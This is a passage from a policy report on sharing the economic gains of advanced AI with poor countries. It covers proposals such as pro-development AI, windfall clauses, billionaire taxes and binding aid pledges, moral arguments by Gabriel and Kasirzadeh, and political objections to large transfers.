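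Latham-Proença's forecast that investors will move money to rich countries raises another difficulty, because foreign shares might then earn a poor country more than machines at home. His advice would then depend on the machines benefiting people other than their owner. If a Malawian fund could earn 10% on foreign shares or 8% on crop-spraying drones, the drones would be the better choice only if neighbouring farmers' larger harvests, or what local firms learned, were worth more than the 2 percentage points of lost return. That is plausible for some machines but not others.

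The FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026) expects countries to earn foreign currency partly from remittances and taxes on overseas workers. The World Bank estimated that migrants sent $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than three times all aid. This income depends on rich countries admitting migrants and on jobs remaining for them as AI advances.

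### Directing AI at poor countries' problems

Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for development at the UN's innovation lab, argues in an essay for the Windfall Trust that sharing money will not be enough. Payments last only as long as powerful people are willing to make them, and recipients whose work nobody needs may have little power to insist that they continue. She argues that cheaper goods will not be enough either, pointing to villages where people have smartphones but live on dirt floors without sanitation.

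She proposes "pro-development AI", systems that people in poor countries help to design for their own problems. Developers would start from a problem instead of looking for uses for a model, and would measure success differently, for example by how productive informal traders become when they work with an AI system. If AI soon becomes able to do everything, people would still have to direct it at neglected needs. Even if a system could discover any drug, someone would have to pay for it to search for drugs that only poor patients would buy. If AI stays better at some tasks than others, it may never gain the skills that poor countries need without separate funding.

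Klinova does not estimate what this would cost or say who would have to pay. Donors have made binding promises of this sort before. They committed $1.5 billion in advance to buy pneumococcal vaccine doses that met a set standard, which gave manufacturers a reason to supply poor countries. A similar promise could reward an AI tool that measurably improved, say, diagnosis in rural clinics. The contract would need to define success well, and doctors' error rates are harder to verify than vaccine doses.

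| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What binds them | Possible amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the 0.7% target | Donor governments | Poor countries | Nothing | $295 billion more than in 2025 |
| Taxing profits where customers live | Largest multinationals | Governments of those countries | A treaty, never in force | $17–32 billion |
| 2% tax on billionaires' wealth | Billionaires | Their home governments | National laws, not yet passed | $200–250 billion |
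| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | People worldwide | Contract | Little until profits pass about $1 trillion |
| Founders' giving | AI founders and staff | Causes they choose | Mostly nothing | $37–100 billion, mostly not for poor countries |
| Public fund of AI shares | Governments that buy shares | Their own citizens | National law | About 4% of the fund |
| Pro-development AI | Donors and companies | Users in poor countries | Nothing yet | No estimate |

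### The moral case

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They contrast obstetric forceps with the three-point seat belt. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, kept the forceps secret for more than three generations while mothers and babies died. Volvo let every carmaker use its seat belt for free, and it spread around the world.

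Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, each of which has a weak point:

- **Human rights.** People have a claim to food, health care and education, and whoever controls a technology that could provide them inherits some of the duty when governments fail. This claim ends once basic needs are met.
- **Beneficence.** Anyone who can do great good at little cost to themselves should do it. Critics reply that building AI costs a great deal. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with the possible benefit, but some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too.
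- **Luck of birth.** A child born in Sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Many people find this unfair without agreeing that it creates a duty for those who did not cause it.
- **Shared knowledge.** AI companies build on centuries of public science and on data that people everywhere have produced. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people owe nothing for benefits they merely happen to receive, but AI companies collect this material deliberately and on an industrial scale. A remote islander may have contributed nothing, though nobody could sort out who did.
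- **Unjust institutions.** Poor countries have to live with trade and property rules that others largely wrote. One rule lets whoever holds power sell a country's minerals, as Congo's rulers did with mines.

Only the fourth argument depends on how people built AI. The others would apply equally to wealth from oil or banking, so someone who already rejects them has no new reason to accept them for AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's practical reason to focus on technology is that governments are not transferring enough money. The aid figures support this, but companies may be just as unwilling to transfer it.

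They also accept that inventors may deserve a larger share, do not say how much everyone else should get, and allow that ordinary sales at affordable prices can sometimes meet the duty. A free chatbot from a company could therefore be enough. But they require the benefit to be real, so a chatbot offered to someone with no phone would not count.

### Political objections to large transfers

Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that American voters are the ones who can influence American AI companies, and that growing AI revenue expands the American tax base. The US government also has reasons to restrict foreigners' access to the strongest models, so other countries might lose the technology as well as the income.

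Voters may also want the money spent at home first. If AI cuts the pay of office workers in Ohio, a senator will find it hard to defend sending cheques to Malawi. Compensating workers could cost 5.3% of GDP, in Tabarrok's example of a falling labour share, while ending extreme poverty worldwide would cost OECD countries 0.47%. The foreign payments would be small enough to add to domestic compensation, but their recipients could not vote against politicians who cancelled them.

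Others object that aid helps bad governments stay in power. Paying people directly by phone partly addresses this objection, since officials never hold the money. But a ruler can still decide who gets an identity card or which regions have a phone signal, and can cut public services because foreigners are feeding the population.

Banerjee, Duflo and Greenstone polled nine OECD countries in early 2026 and found that majorities in them supported more aid, yet governments have been cutting it. Voters seldom choose a party for its aid policy, so a finance minister who needs savings can cut aid at little political risk.

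Donors can make such cuts harder by signing legally binding pledges. Since 2006 several governments, led by Britain, have done this for vaccines, with some pledges lasting 20 years or more. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation sells bonds against those pledges, so the money is available at once and a later government would have to default to take it back. A similar pledge tied to AI tax revenue could protect cash transfers, but a parliament would first have to agree to it.
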